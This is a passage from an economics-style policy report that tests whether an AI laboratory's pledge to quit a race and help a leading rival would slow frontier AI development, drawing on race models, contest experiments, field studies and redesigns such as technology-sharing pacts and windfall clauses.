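| Two | 0.68 | 9 months | 0.50 | 12 months |
| One | 0.27 | 44 months | 0.34 | 36 months |

When three firms become two, each remaining firm slows by 15% in the model with running costs and speeds up by 7% in the model with lump-sum costs. In both models, the wait grows by less than four months. When two firms become one, the wait grows by two to three years. The effect of a pledge therefore depends less on which model is right than on whether the leader still has a rival.

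AI laboratories order chips and build data centres years ahead, which resembles Loury's lump sum, but they also pay salaries, electricity bills and cloud rent as they go. Timing matters too, because Loury's firms choose their investment only once. If OpenAI quit unexpectedly after its rivals had bought their chips, the rivals' speed would not change. If they saw the exit coming, they would probably buy more chips beforehand, which supports the critics' worry about a pledge made years in advance.

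Sah and Stiglitz reached a third result in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*. In their model, the number of firms affects neither the number of research projects in the market nor the effort put into them. If AI worked like that, the remaining laboratories would take up whatever OpenAI dropped, and its exit would not slow progress.

A newcomer could also replace the contestant that withdrew. In Loury's model, firms can enter the race freely, and they do so until expected profit falls to zero. An exit raises the expected profits of the firms that remain, which makes entry more attractive. Few companies could build a frontier laboratory from nothing, but a company just behind the leaders might decide that spending more was now worthwhile.

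### One laboratory fewer in a dangerous race

None of these models includes accidents. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan adds a shared risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each laboratory chooses a constant share for capability research. A higher share gets it sooner through the scenario described earlier, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Its payoff is

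e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe during the takeoff period, where H is the total hazard from all laboratories. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r for the T months that the laboratory takes. In the brackets, B is what the laboratory is worth whether or not it wins, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the laboratory's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early.

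Suppose a laboratory considers taking one month longer. In that month, safety knowledge builds up, which lowers the cumulative hazard from a laboratory working at that pace. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month, V. With N laboratories, each contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so one laboratory's delay lowers the total by only V/N. The delay costs it r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, or Π/(Π + NB). The laboratory accepts the month if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

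V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5. The prize is three times B. With three laboratories, π is one half and the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set the same research share for every laboratory, nobody's odds would change and the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

In the main calibration, a month of delay is worth more when laboratories are racing fast, so a lower hurdle leads to slower research:

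| Laboratories | Hurdle a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if each laboratory has its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |

A single laboratory behaves as it would under the common rule, because it bears all the hazard and has no rivals. An exit from a three-way race adds about ten months and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while an exit from a two-way race adds more than three years and cuts it by 47 points. The last pursuer's exit again has a far larger effect than any earlier one.

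The ten months depend on how the model divides the danger among laboratories. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. When one of three leaves, each of the other two counts half the danger instead of a third, so it has more reason to be careful. Assuming a fixed total would suit a danger that the industry creates collectively.

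If each laboratory's systems carry their own hazard, a laboratory that leaves removes its share without increasing the hazard from the others. The table's last column gives Gan's hurdles for this case. When three laboratories become two, the hurdle falls only to 7.5%. Gan's other figures imply that the two would put about 35% of their computing power into capability research and finish in about 20 months, only two months later than before. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 56%, mostly because one source of danger had gone. An exit from a four-way race would raise the hurdle slightly, from 8.0% to 8.3%, so the remaining three would race a little harder.

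The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and that the prize is half of everything at stake, then picks the κ that makes racing at that speed an equilibrium. If κ were half as large, three laboratories would take 29.4 months, longer than two take at the original value. A modest error in κ could therefore change the time taken as much as an exit would.

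The gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the starting level of danger, and would shrink from 69 points to 21 if racing at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, so laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. Any time gained from an exit would then have no safety value.

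### Holding back without leaving

Gan also considers a laboratory that slows down but stays in the race. Its rivals' chances of winning rise, which can affect them in two ways. If most of a rival's payoff comes from the prize, a rival that already expects to win gains proportionally less from better odds, so it eases off. If the prize is small compared with B, closeness matters more. With several rivals, each one's chance of winning is well below a half, and a rise in that chance brings it nearer to an even contest, where speed affects the odds most. The rival then speeds up. When all the laboratories start level, the others slow down if

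Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two laboratories, restraint by one always slows the other. With three, it slows the others only if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. The prize must be more than eight times that amount with four laboratories, and more than fifteen times with five. In these three cases, the prize must make up more than half, two thirds and three quarters of everything at stake, respectively, so the rewards must be more unequal when there are more laboratories.

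Gan's assumed prize is exactly three times B, so the three-laboratory case sits on the dividing line, and the others don't react to a small amount of restraint. They do slow down if one laboratory holds back a great deal:

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe with one laboratory restrained | Chance if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
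| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Without restraint, the rivals' share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If only one laboratory restrains itself, it achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Gan adds that a voluntary pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

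The last row of the table comes closest to an exit. A laboratory that puts 0.06% of its computing power into capability research takes 69 months, while its rivals take about 20, so it has roughly a 1% chance of winning. But it keeps its customers, its staff and the option of speeding up again. A pledger that quit entirely would free engineers and chips, which rivals could hire or buy. It would also be harder to persuade to return, so rivals could rely on its absence. Gan's laboratories choose their research share once and cannot react midway, so these two kinds of withdrawal are the same in the model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan's companion paper, covers the limits of a single laboratory's commitments.

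The pledger's help adds another complication, because it may open a gap between the two laboratories that remain. Suppose that the help puts the leader a year ahead of the other, and that each laboratory carries its own hazard. In Gan's model, the hurdle for a laboratory whose chance of winning is p is then

3r + 3κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

The leader has a 71% chance of winning, so its hurdle falls from 8.3% to 5.2%. The other laboratory has a 29% chance, and its hurdle is 8.2%, almost the same as in the level three-way race. On these numbers, which hold the gap fixed at a year, the leader slows down but the other laboratory barely does. That is better than both racing at full speed, but the leader still has to worry about a determined rival, a worry the pledge was meant to prevent.

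### When a slowdown leads to another

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed whenever they like, so they can respond to each other over time, unlike the laboratories in Gan's model.

With the numbers used earlier for this model, both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing is therefore better for both when the disaster hazard is below 5% a year, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the equilibrium in that case. The firms do not keep pace with safety permanently in any equilibrium of the simplest kind, in which they respond only to the current state of the race.

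A single firm sees a larger gain from racing. If it takes its rival's progress as given, its own work adds 20 percentage points a year to its profit growth at full speed and 10 at the pace of safety work, so slowing down lowers its growth by 10 points. Above a hazard of 10% a year, avoiding the danger is worth more than those 10 points, so keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing forever no longer is.

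Between 5% and 10%, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which a firm slightly ahead tries the safe pace against a rival that always races. The firm avoids risk until the rival catches up, then races too. Its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

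What holds firms to the safe pace in this middle range is the prospect that a rival will respond to a race by racing. An exit removes that prospect. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, a firm does best by racing against any rival whose future path is fixed, whatever the path. A rival that has quit for good has such a path, so an exit leads to a different result from a slowdown:

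| Disaster hazard when ahead of safety | Two firms | One firm, after its rival quits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race | It races |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both race, or both keep to the safe pace | It races |
| Above 10% a year | Both keep to the safe pace | It keeps to the safe pace |

The last column applies the same reasoning to a case that the paper does not treat separately. In the middle row, a pledge could do harm, because the leader could pause but would no longer want to. The Charter's requirement that the rival be value-aligned is meant to guard against this. The argument also applies only if the firms would have reached the safe pace without the pledge, and in the middle range they might not have.

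Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms each make restraint easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises steadily with how far firms get ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

There is also an argument for pausing first. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on the rival's wish to avoid one. Fudenberg and Koh use this to prove that two firms starting level with safety are each guaranteed at least a certain payoff, which limits how likely a disaster can be by any date. The proof assumes that safety advances at more than half of the firms' top speed, that the firms discount the future heavily, and that a paused firm can start again.

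In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, as an exit would be. A firm can count on its rival to follow only at the ceiling described earlier. If it stops before that point, its rival may carry on.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful that self-interested players will hold back. They argue that a moratorium can serve each state's interest if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, because a state that pauses may still win.

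The paper's formulas give how harmful a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to prefer pausing. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything, and luck matters little (the paper's technological uncertainty is 0.1). If the other state is pausing, a state prefers to pause too when the harm is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the other state is racing, the harm has to be more than about 8.9 times that value. One state's pause therefore makes the other much more willing to pause. Between the two thresholds, each state prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

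When one state is ahead, the effect of a withdrawal depends on which state withdraws. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states behave alike. If the laggard pauses, the leader pauses too, whatever the cost of catastrophe, since it would probably win anyway. If the leader pauses, the laggard keeps racing unless that cost is above about 3.6. An exit pledge produces the more favourable case, because the contestant that withdraws is the one behind. A third contestant close behind the leader would still be tempted to keep racing, as the laggard is when the leader pauses.

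Roussel and colleagues model only two states because few have the computing power and talent to compete. They expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium. They also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government fears catastrophe enough to pass these thresholds.

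### What to measure

The most direct test would compare what the remaining laboratories had planned to spend on research with what they spent after one quit. Lower spending by each laboratory would support Lee and Wilde. Higher spending by each but a lower industry total would support Loury, and an unchanged total would support Sah and Stiglitz. Researchers would need to track new chip orders separately from the use of existing chips, because a laboratory can redirect its computing power within days but takes years to build a data centre.

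No leading laboratory has quit, but some have paused. Researchers could check whether rivals changed their training or release schedules when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. But those rivals had good reason to expect OpenAI to resume, so their response would be better evidence of how rivals react to restraint than to exit.

Gan's condition requires a different measurement, the prize for leading compared with what a laboratory keeps if it loses. Researchers cannot infer this from how fast laboratories race, because a large prize that depends weakly on speed produces the same race as a small prize that depends strongly on it. They would have to estimate the prize's size and its dependence on speed separately. Revenue and market share after one company released a clearly better model would help show how much a month's lead is worth. The value of companies that had fallen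 behind would help show what losing costs.

Researchers would also need to know whether the danger arises separately at each laboratory or from the industry as a whole, since this determines whether an exit from Gan's three-way race gains ten months or two. Records of serious incidents might help, if they showed whether incidents increase with the number of laboratories at the frontier or with the speed at which the frontier advances.

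## How people and firms have behaved in laboratory and real races

Supporters and critics of the pledge both assume that contestants behave roughly as the models predict, racing hardest when level, easing off when they fall behind and trying harder when the prize spread grows. The evidence comes from volunteers playing for small sums in university experiments, and from firms and scientists competing for other prizes. On the whole, people do race hardest when level and try harder for bigger prizes, but they are much less willing to give up than the models predict.

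### A race to 16 points

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a model derived from the one in which a follower with no hope of getting ahead drops out. They paired 94 volunteers anonymously for 470 races. In each round, both players chose to buy 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of the experiment's currency. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, and the loser got nothing. If both bought points in the same round, each received a free point, to represent firms learning from each other's research.

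Players could see each other's totals, and luck played no part. Some races began level, and others began with one player two or four points ahead. Half the races were short, with the trailing player starting on 8 points instead of 0.

In theory, a player who is two or more points behind should give up at once, and the leader should then buy one point a round until it wins. Level players should both buy two points every round and tie. The volunteers bought the following average numbers of points per round:

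| Player's position | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The ranking matches the theory and supports the claim that races are most intense when players are level. But trailing players kept investing, and many of them were further back than the one-point gap at which the theory allows it. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

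Some followers learned from experience to quit. In long races, followers who had played the short ones first bought 0.59 points a round, while those who played the long races first bought 1.10. In short races, the order made almost no difference (0.95 and 0.97). So followers near the finish kept competing even with practice, and AI companies will not get any practice. This weakens the argument that a pledge is redundant because a laggard would quit anyway, and it suggests that a pledger would find it hard to quit.

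In this game, two players who follow the theory from a level start in a long race finish in 6 rounds and together keep 10.4 of the 20 units. If one quit at the start, the other could win by buying one point a round, and the pair would keep 16.8 units, but the race would take 16 rounds. If both stayed and each bought one point a round, they would spend the same total, but the free points would cut the race to 8 rounds. The last-stage example showed the same pattern.

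After a round in which both players had invested and received the free point, leaders also bought about half a point more and followers about one point more. Kassab and Xie conclude that outside knowledge encourages investment. If so, a pledger's help might lead the leader to invest more, speeding it up by more than the help alone would. But a player gets the free point only by investing, so part of the increase may occur because players who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

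### Behaviour when luck matters

In a research race, luck can bring a laggard back into contention. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model, which includes luck, and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so the model may not explain this. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. As the gap widened, the race did not come to resemble a monopoly, in which one firm works at its own pace.

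Zizzo's results seem to weaken the case for the pledge, because if players don't race harder when a rival is close, removing the rival may not slow them much. However, Zizzo did not test an announced exit, which, unlike a widening gap, leaves the leader without a rival who might recover.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied a race with no fixed end and several prizes. In theory, small changes in the game's settings determine whether competition lasts or one side gains a permanent lead. The players responded to these changes much less than predicted, and in most versions one player gained a lasting lead.

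The paper's earlier version, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), reports that investment was highest when rivals were close, though mostly not because of rivalry. A model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better-paying option explained the pattern well.

If AI companies respond to incentives as loosely as these players did, the pledge's smaller effects may never appear. With an assistant's stake of 7, the pledge raised total effort in the race to the trigger from 25 to 28.4, a difference that ordinary misjudgement could hide. The fall to 13.5 at a stake of 40 is more likely to be noticeable. The lasting leads are mildly encouraging for the pledge, since a rival that has led for years is easier to recognise as the leader. But a series of prizes is more like the yearly competition between AI models than a race to AGI, in which a company might get only one chance.

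### Bigger prizes and overspending

The critics' argument depends on contestants trying harder when the lead is worth more, and experiments support this. Sheremeta's (2018) review, *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that total effort rises with the size of the prize, both in contests that use Tullock's formula and in tournaments where the best performance wins.

An experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) varied the prize spread within a research race. A player who was ahead earned a monopoly profit and the laggard earned nothing. Level players shared the whole monopoly profit in one version, shared half of it in another, and got nothing in a third. When level players earned less, they had more to gain by pulling ahead, and a laggard had less to gain by catching up. According to Kassab and Xie's summary of the results, level players then invested more, which supports the critics,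 and laggards invested less.

The experiments in the review also mostly find that weaker players cut back when they face stronger ones, and that total effort falls as the players become more unequal, though Drugov and Ryvkin argue that theory does not guarantee this in general. A pledger with a large stake acts like a weaker player, so these findings favour the pledge.

Sheremeta found that people in 30 experiments using the simplest form of Tullock's contest spent an average of 72% more on effort than the equilibrium prediction. In some experiments the average participant lost money.

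He gives several possible reasons, including mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than the other players. People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. To test this, he had people compete first for money and then for no prize. Those who spent money just to be named the winner also spent more when there was a prize.

Why contestants overspend matters for the pledge. In the race to the trigger without a pledge, each contestant has a prize spread of 50 and should spend 12.5. If each spent 72% more, it would spend 21.5, the amount theory predicts for a spread of 86. If the pleasure of being first explains the whole difference, that pleasure is worth 36 to each side.

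A stake of about 19 would then be enough for the pledge to reduce total effort, compared with 17 before. But the rival would slow down only if the pledger's stake were above about 49, compared with 35 before. This calculation is also illustrative, but it shows that a pledger with a strong wish to be first needs a much larger stake to slow its rival. If people overspend by mistake instead, these thresholds need not change much.

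Sheremeta reports even more overspending in contests between groups, which some researchers explain by loyalty to one's own group and hostility to outsiders. AI companies are also groups, and the pledge would require one of them to work for another.

Contestants who move second also do not always respond as theory predicts. In some experiments they tried to equalise the chances of winning instead of maximising their own earnings. A rival that did this would match the pledger's effort. With a stake of 7, a pledger that committed first would spend 9.5, and the rival would also spend 9.5 instead of 15.5. If the rival committed first at 21.8, a pledger that matched it would nearly double its own spending. The order in which the companies commit could therefore matter even more than the theory suggests.

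### Disk drives, drugs and proteins

Evidence from real races is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence because researchers can usually see how well firms perform but not how hard they try, and performance also depends on ability and luck. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes the research on patent races as mainly theoretical and notes that some scholars call it "highly stylized and counterfactual".

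The genome race does not fit the models in which a laggard gives way to the leader. Celera Genomics started behind the public Human Genome Project, yet Doraszelski counts it as the winner because it completed a draft in 2000. If Celera had pledged in 1998 to quit, the public project would have lost the rival that made it hurry. One race can't establish a rule, but this one shows that starting behind need not discourage a well-funded newcomer.

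Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988 as they competed to store the most data in a given space. Firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to bring out an improved drive. If trailing AI companies behave the same way, an exit would remove one of the harder-working contestants, which strengthens the case for exit pledges. That company would also be unwilling to leave, which strengthens the case that it would break its pledge. But a disk-drive maker that lost one round could try again in the next, so losing mattered much less than it might in a race to AGI.

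*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending. It depended more on the company's expertise, the cost of changing direction and the scientific opportunities available. Companies also tended to succeed when their rivals did, which suggests that they learned from one another.

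If AI companies behaved like drug companies, one company's exit would hardly change the others' pace, so the pledge would neither slow the race nor speed it up. But drug discovery offers many prizes, because several companies can profit from different drugs for the same disease. A company competing for one large prize has more reason to watch its rivals.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied a competition closer to a single-prize race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit. The database includes standard measures of each structure's quality and dates that show how quickly teams worked.

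Hill and Stein estimated in advance how much attention each protein was likely to attract. The more promising proteins drew more competition, and teams finished them faster but produced worse structures. This pattern was much weaker among large consortia whose scientists had less to gain from being first.

Races to solve protein structures provide the best field evidence that people who race spend more and also cut quality. This evidence supports both sides, since it suggests that scientists take more care when they have less to gain from being first, and rush when first place is more valuable. The comparison with the consortia is especially relevant, because giving the assistant a large stake also reduces what a contestant gains by coming first. However, a later team can correct a poor protein structure, and a losing team can often still publish, while there may be no equivalent of either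 after an AI disaster.

### Cooperation that ends near the finish

Silipo's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (2005) comes closest to testing something like the pledge. In its model, two firms can research together or separately and can end their cooperation later. Firms that start level cooperate at first. They break the agreement in the last stage if they expect to compete fiercely in selling the finished product, but cooperate to the end if they can divide the market afterwards.

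In the model, when one firm is a step ahead, the two cooperate only if racing would lose money and working together would save a lot. If the gap is wider, they never cooperate. Firms that do cooperate move slowly towards the discovery. Data from 86 experimental races supported these predictions, though the pattern was less clear than in the model.

Silipo's findings mostly suggest that the pledge would be broken. It requires cooperation near the finish, when one side is ahead, and his firms tend not to cooperate then. They keep cooperating only if the loser can expect a good share of what comes afterwards, as a pledger would through the assistant's stake. Joint research is also slow, which supports the hope that cooperation would leave more time for precautions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because his firms share a discovery, while a pledger gives up first place.

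Other experiments examine cooperation without an exit. *Public subsidies and cooperation in research and development* (Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022), for example, studies whether subsidies make two competing firms more willing to cooperate in research. None of the experiments described here lets a player promise in advance to quit and help a rival. Sheremeta's review leaves out alliances between contestants, so a search of the literature on alliances might still find such an experiment.

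### An experiment on the pledge itself

Researchers could adapt Kassab and Xie's game to test the pledge. Each purchase of points should sometimes fail, so that a follower has a real chance of catching up and some reason to break its promise. The trigger could be a rival who is at least two points ahead and within six points of the finish. Each version of the game would then test a different claim:

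| Version of the game | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No promise | How people play without a pledge |
| One player promises to quit, and the software enforces it | Whether the early race speeds up and the leader slows down after the exit |
| The same promise without enforcement | Whether players keep it |
| Unenforced promise, and players see only rough estimates of each other's points | Whether players admit that the trigger has been met |
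| Three players, one enforced promise | Whether the remaining two slow down |

The researchers should also vary what the pledger earns after quitting. Payments of 1.4 and 8 units would be 7% and 40% of the prize, matching the low and high stakes in the worked examples. Half the pledgers could then use their own money to buy points for the leader, which would show whether people help a rival after they quit.

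An experiment could study safety by letting players buy points more cheaply at the risk of losing the prize for everyone. In the AI race experiment described earlier, players who were behind took the unsafe option more often, so the enforced promise should reduce that risk if it makes the laggard quit in time. Each player's first race would deserve the most attention, since followers in Kassab and Xie's long races behaved differently with practice.

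An experiment would need many more people to detect the harm that critics fear than the benefit that supporters hope for. In the worked example, effort rises 14% at a stake of 7 and falls 46% at a stake of 40. In Kassab and Xie's long races, the middle half of the players averaged between 0.85 and 1.46 points a round. With that much variation, and counting each player as a separate observation, an experiment would need roughly 120 people in each version to detect the 14% rise reliably, and about a dozen to detect the 46% fall.

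## Can the pledge be redesigned so that it works?

Some objections to the pledge apply only to OpenAI's wording, which a company could change, while others apply to any promise to quit a race and help the leader. Trying out better terms can help tell them apart. In return for staying out, the leader could give the pledger technology or a share of the winnings. Rivals could also make the same promise to each other, and an outsider could decide when one of them has reached the trigger.

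### Technology in return for staying out

Under the Charter, the contestant that quits also helps the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) proposes instead that the leader help the laggard. The laggard gives up the most powerful technology, and the leader shares its other discoveries.

In this model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period a state can choose to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and, in the main example, gives it a 40% chance of a discovery. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Research also causes random accidents that hurt both states. Ordinary discoveries bring continuing benefits, and a state gains twice as much from one that its rival lacks. The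 state that reaches transformative AI first gains 1 in every later period, while the other loses 4.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps only the discovery that wins the race. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both race from then on.

Stafford and Trager find that in this example the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The values below, from solving the model at their settings, show why. They are in units of one period's research cost and exclude what each state already earns from its knowledge. The leader's values are for the moment when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share.

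| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Laggard's value: pact / race | Leader's value: share / stop sharing and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 26.8 / 23.7 |
| Two discoveries | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 26.8 / 26.0 |
| Three discoveries | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 26.8 / 27.3 |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race. If it is three behind, it is too weak to worry the leader, which would rather stop sharing. If it is two behind, both sides prefer the pact, but the leader prefers it by only 3%, so a small change in the settings could end it.

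Higher stakes can make the pact possible, because the leader then has more to lose from a race. If the penalty for losing were 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader would never share. When ordinary discoveries have low value, a distant laggard gives up without a pact. When their value is very high, there is no gap at which both sides would accept the pact.

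The pact avoids the problem with cash described earlier, that either side could gain by breaking the deal once the other had kept its part. Regular payments don't always solve that problem. The gap widens while the laggard sits out, and eventually the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and rejoins earlier. The leader foresees that too, so the deal collapses before it starts. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. In some other cases, payments work where sharing does not.

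Sharing works because it keeps the laggard's threat to return as strong as it was at the start. This suggests a flaw in the Charter's exit, which sounds permanent. Fudenberg and Koh's results support this concern, because in the middle range of danger a firm keeps to a safe pace only if its rival can respond. A pledger who wants this protection would need to keep a research team and computing power in reserve, which is expensive.

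Neither side needs to see everything the other does. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact may still hold when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or costly, because an accident would expose the cheating. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This can fail through bad luck if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share.

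The historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. Other countries wanted something in return, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. But some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb, and an AI leader that shared its ordinary discoveries would run a similar risk.

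This design mainly addresses the objection that the promise would not be kept. It does little about the objection that a pledge makes rivals race harder to get ahead, and it may make that problem worse. At the settings above, being two discoveries ahead is worth about 66 more than being two behind if the states race, and about 76 more under the pact. In Tullock's simplest contest, the pact would therefore make an earlier race for the lead about 15% more intense. The two sides also have to agree on the size of the gap, which in this example has to be exactly right.

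The pact delays transformative AI only slightly, because the leader in this model always works at the same speed. The average arrival time is 25 periods, compared with 23.5 if both sides race from a gap of two. The expected number of accidents falls by nearly half, since only one side is doing research. Two companies that tried this would also run into the antitrust limits described earlier.

Stafford and Trager briefly suggest, but don't model, that an altruistic contestant could instead offer to help whichever racer is safest. If the others feared that help enough, they would all be careful, and the altruist might never have to provide it. Such a pledge would reward care rather than position, which addresses the critics' main complaint. But the threat would have little effect if the safest racer were so far behind that help couldn't change who wins.

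### A share of the winnings

A contestant that expects a share of the prize is hurt less by losing. Bova, Müller and Harack study this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, where firms agree beforehand that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. They add this agreement to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which firms can cut safety to get ahead.

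Let w be the share that the winner donates and e the firms' enmity. Let d measure how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If no disaster happens, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − w) + w(1 − d)

loser: (1 − w)(1 − e) + w(1 − d)

Both get the same value from the donated part, so a larger donation reduces the difference in value between winning and losing. The table uses a prize of 100, a d of 0.4, a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.88, which is the pledger's enmity from earlier with a stake of 7.

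| Share donated | Value of winning | Value of losing | Resulting enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Half | 80 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Four fifths | 68 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The leader can gain from agreeing to give most of the money away. Without the clause, it has a 23% chance of an outcome worth 100 to it. If the firms agree to donate 85% of the money, the leader can take every precaution without the other firm overtaking it, and is certain of an outcome worth 66 to it.

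The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one to give up its profits. A firm that doesn't yet know its position gains from donating everything if d is below 1 minus its expected payoff without a clause. That limit is about 0.4 for two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. With an enmity of 0.88 and capabilities between 0 and 1, it is about 0.79 for two firms and 0.94 for five. Firms in a more dangerous race would therefore be willing to sign even if they liked the causes less.

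Once positions are known, only the leader might refuse to sign, because any clause that suits the leader also suits the others. A leader far enough ahead to take every precaution without the pledge has nothing to gain from it and would refuse. So a laboratory that hopes for a share has a better chance if the pledge is signed before anyone has a clear lead.

These donations go to charity, so they raise the pledger's stake only as far as it cares about the causes. That might be enough for a laboratory that took the Charter's mission literally. If the laboratory had investors to repay, the leader would have to pay it directly.

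Suppose that in the last-stage example, again with illustrative numbers, the rival owes the pledger 15% of the prize if the rival wins, and the pledger cares only about money. After the pledger quits, the rival's position is worth 60 instead of 73, which is still more than the 57 it is worth if the pledger keeps racing. The pledger's share is worth about 12.5, compared with 7 if it keeps racing. Any share between about 8% and 19% leaves both better off than if the pledger keeps racing.

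In the race to the trigger, this changes the critics' result. The rival now gains 60 instead of 73 from getting ahead, and the pledger has less to lose from falling behind. Total effort is 24.3, compared with 28.4 under a pledge with a stake of 7 and 25 with no pledge. The leader slows down slightly after the exit because its prize is smaller, and the expected wait rises from 3.7 to 4.1 years.

A share also makes the pledger more likely to admit that the trigger has been met, because it now gains by doing so. But a share doesn't stop the rival from exaggerating its lead, since a rival that was actually level would still gain about 28 by persuading the pledger to quit.

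The pledge is weakest after the race, when the winner has to pay. Bova and colleagues call the clause a credible commitment because they find that firms would rarely want to abandon it when they learn who is ahead. But the winner is most tempted to break the pledge later, once it has the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the same difficulty for states. A penalty deters a broken promise only if it exceeds the gain from breaking it, and sums that look large now may look trivial after AI has transformed the economy. If the pledge is a percentage, the payment grows with the prize, but the gain from refusing to pay grows too.

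### I will if you will

A rival's achievements can trigger OpenAI's promise even if the rival has promised nothing in return, so OpenAI could be bound to help a competitor that would never have helped it. A reciprocal pledge would bind each laboratory only if the other had made the same promise.

The difference appears in the payoffs from the race to the trigger. The table compares pledges in which the assistant's position is worth 7 with pledges that include the 15% share.

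| Arrangement | Expected payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 19.5 each | 25 |
| One pledges, stake 7 | Pledger 16.3, rival 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Both pledge, stake 7 | 23.5 each | 33 |
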